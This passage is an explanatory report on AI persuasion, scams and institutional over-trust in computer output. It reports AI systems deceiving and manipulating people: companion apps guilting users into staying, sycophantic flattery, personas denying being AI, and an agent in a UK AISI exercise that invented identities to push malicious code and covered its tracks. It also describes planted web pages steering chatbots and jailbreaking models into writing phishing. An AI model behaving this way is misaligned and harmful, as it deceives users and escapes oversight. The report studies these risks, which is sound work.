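People were also reluctant to spread what they had come to believe. In the fourth experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and estimated how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by about nine points, which could be chance. Perhaps people worry about looking foolish in public. Their reluctance protects their friends but not themselves, since they may still act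 on the belief in private.

All the participants started out unsure, with an average belief of about 55 in the first experiment, so they were probably easier to persuade than committed believers or sceptics. People who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in both directions, while frequent AI users shifted theirs less. Frequent users may have learned some caution from seeing chatbots make mistakes, but the experiments did not test this.

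### When the assistant has a sponsor

In all these experiments, people used a chatbot once and had no particular reason to trust it. A company whose assistant people already trust could take advantage of that trust through advertising.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked product recommendations into its answers. It inferred the user's interests and personality from the conversation, identified the topic, and randomly picked one of ten products for that topic. The 179 participants used a version with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts.

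People rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers without adverts. Of the people shown labelled adverts, 49% still did not notice any advertising. When participants learned what the chatbot had been doing, they described it as manipulative and intrusive, even though they had rated its answers highly.

It is less certain whether the adverts changed what people did. In an article that Inside Retail republished from The Conversation, Tang and his colleague Kang Shin write that many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions, and that some had "outsourced" their decision-making to it. These are people's own accounts, not records of what they bought. An answer that names a particular calorie-counting app may also seem more useful than one that recommends counting calories.

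This case is like that of the pension saver whose chatbot earns a commission from the fund it recommends. The advertising chatbot picked products at random from a list, so its choice did not show which was best, but users took it for impartial advice. When Tang and Shin wrote their article, OpenAI was introducing adverts in ChatGPT but had promised that the adverts would not alter its answers. If OpenAI keeps that promise, its adverts will be more like those beside a newspaper column than those in this experiment.

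An outsider with no control over a chatbot may be able to achieve something similar. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a company or a government can publish pages in the hope that a chatbot will find them and repeat their claims. Tang and colleagues' system could advertise obscure products that the language model had never encountered in training, because the system supplied a description for the model to use. A planted web page could supply a description in the same way. The user trusts the assistant, and both she and the operator may be unaware that an interested party wrote the source. The researchers in these experiments controlled the chatbot's instructions or the material it used, so the experiments do not show how often outsiders succeed.

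### Companion apps that don't want to say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, a romantic partner or a source of emotional support. Many earn money from adverts, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what such apps do when a user tries to leave.

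Researchers first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three datasets, between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and in long conversations the share could exceed half. The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said it was leaving. In 37% of 1,200 such farewells, the companion replied with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies appealed to guilt, such as "You're leaving already?", and others appealed to curiosity, for example by offering to show the user a selfie.

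Experiments with 3,300 American adults tested whether the tactics work. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally write very little after saying goodbye, so even a few extra messages can produce a large multiple. People stayed because they were curious or angry rather than because they were enjoying themselves, which is more troubling than the size of the effect.

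This is some of the clearest evidence that commercial chatbots already use manipulative tactics without a researcher telling them to. The harm in any one conversation is probably a few wasted minutes, but it could add up for a lonely person who talks to a companion every night. The tactics can also hurt the company, because people who received them felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app or criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling.

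The replies alone don't show who is responsible for them. A company might have instructed its model to keep users from leaving, or it might have trained the model on long conversations, from which the model could have picked up the tactics without anyone choosing them.

### Flattery that nobody intended

Flattery is the best-known example of such a side effect. AI researchers call a chatbot's tendency to praise users and agree with what they already believe "sycophancy". De Freitas and colleagues trace it to training on people's preferences, which can reward a model for agreeing with them. This can happen without the developers wanting it, and it may embarrass them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model had become too flattering.

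Some experiments on deliberate manipulation show why ratings are a poor guide for training, since a developer who used them would be rewarding a model for misleading people. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, people rated the chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and rated its arguments as stronger. The researchers suggest that it seemed more collaborative because it confirmed a suspicion people already had. Trust in AI also rose more among the people it misled. The paper reports the opposite preference when it pools all four experiments and leaves out conversations in which the chatbot disobeyed, so the pattern may not be general. Tang's participants similarly preferred answers with hidden adverts.

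Flattery learned in training can look the same as deliberate manipulation, so a user who receives a warm, admiring reply cannot tell whether it serves a hidden goal. When Sabour and colleagues gave their chatbot a list of tactics, it mostly chose pleasant ones. In the emotional tasks, 46% of its replies associated the bad option with good feelings and 15% used charm, while only 5% tried to make the person feel guilty.

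A manipulator pushes everyone towards the same fund or candidate, whereas a flatterer pushes people further in whatever direction they already lean. If the pension saver is inclined to keep her guaranteed income, a flattering chatbot will harmlessly praise her prudence, but if she is eager to move the money, it will praise her boldness just when she needs someone to object.

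## Does AI make fraud and impersonation more effective?

Fraud is the clearest case of a malicious user turning AI against other people, and one of the few kinds of manipulation for which police forces publish totals. A fraudster usually needs the victim's trust only until the money arrives, whereas the companies behind companion apps and sponsored chatbots can lose customers if people feel deceived.

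A social engineer needs a target, a pretext (the false story that explains the contact), enough trust for the target to believe it, and a request. A fraudster after the pension saver's money has to find out that she has an old workplace pension, pose as the provider, keep her from ringing the real one and get her to approve the transfer. An AI system can gather public information about her for a few cents and write to her in fluent English, even if the fraudster doesn't speak it. It can also hold the long, friendly conversations that build trust, which take up most of the labour in some scams. It helps less after the request, because the fraudster still needs a convincing place for her to send the money and a way to hide it from the police.

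### Phishing emails written by AI

A phishing message is made to look trustworthy so that the recipient will click a link, reveal a password or pay. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that looked people up online, then wrote and sent each person an email without human help. They tested it on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of email. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages.

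| Kind of email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% (3 of 26) |
| Written by human experts | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% (14 of 26) |
| The same, with human corrections | 56% (14 of 25) |

The paper concludes that AI performed on par with human experts, but with about 25 people in each group, the results are compatible with a true gap of 20 percentage points in either direction.

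The experiment also did not compare writing skill alone, because the experts wrote one email offering research work to students of any subject, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient. The experts' general offer suited participants from universities, and Heiding and colleagues expect it would do worse with a more mixed audience. The spam email was poor, so the rise from 12% to 54% shows that a well-aimed email works better than a poor one, whether a person or an AI writes it.

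Clicking a link also does not show that a person would have lost money. The researchers did not test whether anyone would enter a password, and a student who opens a link about a research project in her own field has not obviously been careless.

AI clearly reduced the amount of work. Researching a person and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the tool did both for roughly four cents. Studies from the year before had found that AI needed human help to match experts. The 2024 models are now long out of date. Newer ones are unlikely to write worse emails, but the experiment cannot show how many more people would click on theirs.

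In a later study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and twelve (11%) clicked at least one link. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

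The difference between this 11% and the earlier 54% doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. The emails came from general templates, such as an offer of free coffee, not from research into each person. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have put them on their guard. The study shows that AI-written phishing works on some older people, but not that it works better than phishing written by a human, which nobody in the study received.

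Heiding and Lermen also tested whether six leading models would write scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least willing. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time for at least one way of asking. Developers cannot easily fix this by training models to refuse more often, because a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intention. A model that refused every request for a persuasive email with a link and a deadline would also refuse honest charities.

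### A week of friendly messages

Some of the most damaging scams last for months. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger starts a friendship or courtship online and eventually steers the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where the people typing the messages are often victims of human trafficking.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI agent could do the trust-building part of a scam. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were people. One was human, and the other was an AI agent with an invented life story that imitated the way people text. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI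 compared with 18% for the human. Participants also rated the AI higher on emotional trust and sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages.

The gap in compliance amounts to about six people. The human partners were recruited from a university and had six hours of training, so the AI outperformed novices, not scammers. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real operators have months of practice and the desperation of forced labour. The human partner also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity app, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app.

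The participants had agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas someone who gets an unexpected message from a stranger can ignore it. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. In the donation experiment described earlier, an AI out-persuaded experienced professionals, but in a single conversation and for a few pence. Neither experiment shows that an AI would take more money than a practised criminal.

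The experiment is better evidence that an AI can pass as human for a week. Several participants had doubts, and one asked whether AI was writing the answers, but a simple excuse reassured nearly all of them. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues put this down to hindsight. It may also be much easier to pick the AI out of two partners than to suspect, for no particular reason, that a new friend is an AI.

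Asking the AI directly would not have helped. In a separate test, the researchers gave the same kind of persona to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each one five questions about whether it was an AI, repeating the set 20 times. The models kept up the human identity every time. Commercial filters that scan for harmful messages also failed to detect the fraud in 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. They flagged some conversations, but only because they misclassified harmless remarks as abuse. Most of a romance scammer's messages are kind, and the fraud lies in the purpose of the whole conversation.

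Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made the first contact and built trust. The rest included senior operators, who then took over to extract money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies.

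None of them described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than enough use of a language model. The senior operators also considered the final stage too valuable to leave to a machine.

### The arithmetic of a scam

A gang choosing between people and AI cares about more than which is the better talker. Its return on a scam is roughly

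return = people contacted × share who comply × average loss − cost

The table applies this to three versions of the same scam. All the numbers are invented, and the gang spends $15,000 in each case.

| | Ordinary staff | Staff who are twice as persuasive | A cheap chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per conversation | $15 | $15 | $0.50 |
| People contacted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Share who comply | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
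| Victims | 10 | 20 | 150 |
| Average loss | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Return | $5,000 | $25,000 | $285,000 |

The chatbot is half as persuasive as the ordinary staff, but the gang earns 57 times as much because it can afford 30 times as many conversations. If the gang contacted only the original 1,000 people, it would still make $9,500, nearly twice what it made with staff.

Cheaper conversation also changes who is worth targeting. With ordinary staff, the gang has to take more than $1,500 from each victim to cover its costs ($15 ÷ 0.01), but with the chatbot it needs only $100 ($0.50 ÷ 0.005). According to Gressel and colleagues, scammers currently drop people of limited means early on because weeks of conversation with them would cost too much. If conversation became cheap enough, scammers would no longer have that reason to drop them.

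Heiding and colleagues' economic model supports the same point with less extreme numbers. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment of $136, so at a click rate of 54% an email brings in about $1.73 on average. An email that an expert spends half an hour on, at an average Russian wage, costs $2.75, so the fraudster loses about a dollar. The AI version costs about 14 cents, including a minute of somebody's time, and makes about $1.60 in profit. Both versions have the same click rate, so the whole difference comes from labour. A fraudster who also had to pay to build the tool would need to email about 10,000 people to break even.

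The 2.35% comes from legitimate online marketing because the researchers found no credible figure for fraud. They point out that their model probably overstates the profits, since it leaves out the work of turning a click into a payment.

That omitted work could limit the gang's return. If the gang in the table had only enough senior staff to handle 40 victims, the chatbot's return would fall from $285,000 to $65,000. People might also become warier if every gang sent 30 times as many messages. The third column is also based on a price that the compounds had not yet seen for long conversations, since their managers still found coerced workers cheaper. The column shows what gangs could gain if AI keeps getting cheaper or police raids make the compounds harder to run.

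### Cloned voices and faces

Fraudsters can also use AI to impersonate people on video. The best-known case is the fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing but then joined a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them AI-generated imitations, and transferred about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million). The call overcame the employee's suspicion because seeing a familiar face used to be good evidence of who was speaking, and the employee still relied on it.

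Fraudsters have imitated public figures too. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists an alert about a campaign to impersonate senior US officials. The impostors tried to get into the personal accounts of current and former officials and their contacts by sending them text messages and AI-generated voice messages. A government official's voice is easy to copy because so many recordings of it are public.

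Most targets are less prominent. The security company Bitdefender describes a Florida woman who lost $15,000 after scammers called her using a clone of her daughter's voice and pretended the daughter had been in a car crash. Criminals made calls like this long before voice cloning, relying on an actor, a bad phone line and the parent's fear. It is therefore often hard to know afterwards whether a call used a cloned voice and, if it did, whether the scam would have worked without it.

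These cases show that AI impersonation can succeed, sometimes on a very large scale, but not how often it does, because failed attempts rarely make the news.

### What the official totals count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it also counted complaints related to AI. There were 22,364 of these (2.2% of all complaints), with reported losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

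The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. The mix of crimes can explain this gap, so it does not show that AI makes scams twice as lucrative. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. These are expensive with or without AI, at about $118,000 per complaint.

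PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the total covers complaints that "contained references to" AI, so it depends on what victims noticed. Someone who lost money to a bogus fund that claimed to trade with AI might well mention AI, even if only people had deceived him. But a victim who received polished, affectionate messages for three months would have no reason to mention a language model, even if one had written them. The FBI has said that the figures may be too low.

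The official total for AI-related losses could be far too low. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of the 2025 losses, about eight times that total, to cryptocurrency investment fraud, which it says Southeast Asian gangs largely carry out with trafficked labour. All 34 of Gressel's recent interviewees reported daily use of ChatGPT in this industry. If their compounds were typical, AI helped write some of the messages behind much of the $7.2 billion.

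A fraud can involve AI without AI having caused the loss. The same gangs were stealing large sums before they had language models, and many of these victims would have lost their money anyway. Measuring AI's effect would require knowing how much the gangs would have stolen without it, which can't be determined from counts of complaints. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if every dollar in the AI category was a new loss, the category would account for only about a fifth of the increase. The FBI first counted AI separately in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

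European figures have similar limits. Europol, the EU's police agency, published its annual assessment of online crime in April 2026. As Riehle (2026) summarises it in *IOCTA 2026*, Europol judges that generative AI is helping fraudsters make scams more convincing and personal, and expects autonomous systems to automate parts of the process. ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* puts losses from online fraud in the EU at $64.1 billion in 2025, but this covers fraud of every kind. It is also more than three times the $17.7 billion that the FBI recorded for online fraud, so the two figures were probably not calculated in the same way.

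INTERPOL (2026) goes further and says that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. This could be because AI makes gangs richer or because rich, well-organised gangs are the ones that adopt AI, so it would be unwise to put the ratio into the formula above as an effect of AI.

### An agent that invented colleagues

In every case described so far, a person decided to deceive someone and used AI to do it. In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive people although nobody had told them to. This happened during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The agents had to break into a simulated network, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of them used their access to the real internet.

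One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, has to approve each change. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

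The agent had carried out every step of social engineering itself. It had picked a target, invented a pretext, tried to gain trust by making it look as if several people agreed, and made its request. The harm came from the system's own conduct, not from a malicious user. According to AISI, the agent deceived people as a by-product of trying to solve the exercise it had been set.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to see what the models could do at their most capable. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training did not need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. This mistake cannot fully explain the misbehavior, which also occurred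 in runs where the agents had what they needed.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. But most of the 19 came from one agent's sustained effort, and not all involved deceiving people, so 10 in 122 is not the rate at which these models use social engineering. The rate in ordinary use, with the filters on, could be much lower, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

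AISI has mixed evidence on whether the agent understood that it was acting in the real world or thought the maintainers were part of the exercise. The difference matters for judging the agent's motives, but much less for the maintainer, who was a real person dealing with fake colleagues either way. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

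AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, which it attributes largely to ordinary caution. One member of the public, for example, suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI also warns that in several cases the attempts nearly succeeded, and that people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

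## How does trust in computer output do harm through institutions?

The maintainer who faced an AI agent's invented colleagues could refuse their code, but someone whom an institution's computer has marked as a debtor or a thief has much less freedom. That person may never have used or trusted the system. What happens to them depends on whether officials, prosecutors and judges believe the output, and in several countries they have acted on wrong output for years.

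### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-documented case is the British Post Office scandal, which involved an accounting system called Horizon. The state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The system recorded transactions and added them up. It was not AI, and it did not learn from data or predict anything.

Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most of the branches. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon showed how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to make up the difference. Some who could not pay signed accounts they knew did not balance, because otherwise they could not open the next day. Signing exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office employed its own investigators and brought its own prosecutions.

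Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000. It doubled as she followed their instructions. The Post Office charged her with theft even though its investigator had reported finding no evidence of it, and dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021.

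Two years earlier, in a case brought by about 550 subpostmasters, the High Court had found that bugs in Horizon had created shortfalls. In one incident, a screen froze while a branch was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. The subpostmaster pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame.

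The Law Gazette counts more than 900 subpostmasters convicted between 1999 and 2015, and The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number wrongly prosecuted at about 1,000. Many others never went to court but paid for losses that did not exist. The Law Gazette reports an estimated 10,000 eligible claimants in the compensation schemes. Scottish Local Retailer's *Report calls for urgent action on Post Office Horizon scandal* says the scandal has been linked to at least 13 suicides. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

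The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. That volume deals mainly with the human impact and compensation. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists institutional culture and government oversight as separate subjects, and the inquiry still had Volume 1 at the top of its website in July 2026. But Williams has already concluded that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system was capable of errors, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*.

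Misplaced trust is therefore only part of the explanation. Some people at the Post Office defended Horizon despite having good reason to doubt it. The magistrates, judges and juries who heard the cases mostly had no such reason, and English law encouraged them to believe the computer.

### The legal presumption

From the mid-1980s until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal trial had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and lawyer, described this rule in the House of Lords in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

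The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the rule, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then applied a common-law presumption, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Commission's conclusions were wrong.

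A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu had access to Horizon's error logs, not the subpostmasters. To get the logs, the defence had to persuade a court that there was something worth looking for, which was difficult without having seen them.

The presumption also makes it easy to confuse a system that is usually right with an accusation that is probably right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12,000 branches each submit 12 sets of accounts a year, and that the software creates a large false shortfall in one set out of 10,000. That is a very low error rate, but it produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals each year, and each theft produces one shortfall, there are 12 genuine ones. The probability that any given shortfall is the software's fault is then

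14.4 ÷ (14.4 + 12) ≈ 0.55

Over half of the accused would be innocent, even though the system got 99.99% of its accounts right. A court told only about the system's general reliability would be badly misled.

The government has argued that the presumption was not the main cause. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption could protect against a party that misleads the court. This is true of a prosecutor who is determined to lie, but a prosecutor who has to show that the system worked must check the fault records and can no longer win by saying nothing about them. The ministry accepts that a change could help defendants and put more of the onus on whoever supplies the evidence.

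A better argument for keeping some form of presumption is the expense of proving that every computer record is reliable. A fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents, and it would be absurd to call an engineer to vouch for every text message. But courts could vary how much proof they require, since an undisputed text message needs far less testing than an accounting system whose output is the only evidence that a crime took place.

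### Where reform stands

The ministry asked for evidence between January and April 2025. According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), the ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records.

Chakrabarti's amendment of February 2026 would have brought back the old rule. She withdrew it and proposed a milder version in March. This would remove the presumption and make computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. In the March debate, also on Parallel Parliament, the Conservative Lord Keen complained that the government had had enough time, since its call for evidence had closed almost a year before.

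She also withdrew the second amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that after meeting the minister he believed she was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of an Act. He also described a letter in which she compared other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said "their criminal processes have not ground to a halt", according to Parallel Parliament.

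The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026, and the question passed to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved draft amendments, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) places the amendments in Part 20, on hearsay, and describes them as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admissibility. Even if the committee adopts them, they will probably leave the presumption in place.

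The next set of rules, made on 29 June 2026, does not seem to include them. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which takes effect on 5 October 2026, amends Part 18 and then Part 24, with nothing on Part 20. English criminal courts therefore still appear to presume that a computer was working, nearly seven years after the High Court's judgment on Horizon.

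### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

The computer system in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the subject of a 2023 Royal Commission report, did what officials had designed it to do. Between 2015 and 2019, it compared the income people had declared when claiming benefits with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

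Averaging income over the year gives wrong answers for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. If each dollar of income reduces the benefit by 50 cents (a simplified version of the real rule), her average income of A$1,000 a fortnight reduces her benefit to zero. She appears to owe A$6,500, the benefit she received over 13 fortnights, when she owes nothing.

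The government raised about A$1.7 billion in invalid debts against more than 430,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The Dutch scandal concerned benefits that help parents pay for childcare. A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The tax authority had demanded that parents repay a full year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. For many families this came to tens of thousands of euros. The tax authority also used a risk-scoring model trained on past cases to choose applications for closer checks. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and the Dutch data protection authority later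 found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

### Wrong output or harsh policy?

One way to separate the effects of trust in the output from those of policy is to ask whether a flawless computer would have prevented the harm. At the Post Office it largely would have, because there would have been no false shortfalls to prosecute. But policy also mattered, because accounting errors led to prison sentences through the Post Office's decisions to make subpostmasters pay without establishing the cause, to prosecute them, and to keep quiet about the faults.

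The arithmetic in Australia's Robodebt scheme was correct, so a flawless computer would not have helped much. The fault lay in the decision to treat an average as a fact and to continue despite legal warnings. Calling that decision excessive trust in a computer would be misleading. Trust played a role later, when people paid because they assumed that an official figure must be right.

The Dutch case falls in between. The model influenced whose applications officials examined, so a fairer one would have spread the harm differently. But a family would still have lost its entire benefit over a missing signature, because officials applied the law that way. For years the country's highest administrative court upheld their approach. Politicians and managers may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for a policy they chose.

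### Why the errors lasted

All three scandals went on for years after people had begun to complain. The same four steps kept the errors in place:

1. Output becomes a record. A figure that began as a calculation enters an account or a case file, and the next official reads it as a fact. A Horizon shortfall became "money missing from the branch", and an Australian average became "income earned".
2. The burden of proof passes to the person affected. Australian officials had previously asked employers for pay records. Robodebt left recipients to find payslips that could be several years old, and often added a 10% penalty to the debt.
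3. Staff lack the means or the incentive to contradict the system. Helpline workers at the Post Office could not inspect Horizon's code. In Australia, tribunal members rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and the scheme carried on.
4. Complaints count as signs of guilt. After a jury convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra in 2010, a Post Office lawyer hoped that her case would deter others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". Dutch officials labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

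The fourth step does the most to prolong an error because it removes the evidence people could use to correct it. If a hundred subpostmasters report the same unexplained loss, an engineer should suspect the software. The Post Office instead treated subpostmasters who reported losses as suspects, and told many of them that nobody else was having problems.

These cases became public because they went so badly, so they do not show how often automated systems fail in this way. An office that finds a faulty calculation in its first month and apologises does not face a public inquiry. Institutions also believed wrong paper files, but a computer makes it easier to repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone looks at a single case.

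### The ironies of automation

Institutions often respond to this danger by assigning a person to check the system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained why that is harder than it sounds. Engineers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

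Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators who mainly monitor a machine also lose the skills they need to take over from it, because manual skill fades without use and knowledge is easier to recall when it is used often. Yet they need more skill than before, because the machine handles the routine cases and leaves them only the unusual ones.

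The damage appears after a delay. The first operators of an automated plant do well because they learned the work by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. A manager who sees few failures is likely to cut the training budget instead.

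A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that doctors' skill can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were highly experienced. The study was not randomised, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain some of the drop, and the figures cover only a few months.

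The same problem can arise in an office. After ten years of automated assessments, a benefits department may employ nobody who has ever worked one out from payslips. Its reviewers can then confirm that the system followed its procedure, but not that the answer is right. Checking was easier in Skitka's flight simulator, where the correct reading was on the same screen.

### Invented sources in courts and official reports

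Generative AI produces a new kind of false record, a reference to a source that does not exist. A language model has learned what legal citations look like, so it can write a convincing case name, court and date even when no such case exists.

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held about 500 cases by autumn 2025 and has grown since. The total is a minimum because it includes only cases where somebody noticed the invented material and a court mentioned it. The rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, who are least able to check a citation.

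In a claim against Qatar National Bank that the English High Court considered in 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client for the legal research, a reversal of their usual roles. The client had used AI tools, and neither of them checked the results.

In most of these cases the error did not last, because an opposing lawyer or a judge looked for the source and could not find it. An invented judgment is much easier to expose than a fault in Horizon, because both sides can search legal databases. But this check can fail. In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order drafted by one side's lawyer that relied on two non-existent cases. A chatbot probably invented them, though the lawyer never explained where they came from. The order stood until June 2025, when the state's Court of Appeals threw it out and fined the lawyer $2,500.

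Consultants have made the same mistake in work for governments. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 it had charged an Australian government department for a report on an automated system for penalising benefit recipients. A Sydney academic had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judge in a Robodebt case. Deloitte replaced the report with a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

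That reassurance can be read in two ways. The false references may have been decoration, added to conclusions based on real work. If so, the errors did little practical harm, but the references did not support the conclusions either, and a reader who took their number as a sign of careful research was mistaken. Or some of the conclusions may have depended on the false references and needed a second look. An outsider cannot easily tell which is true.

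### When many offices consult one system

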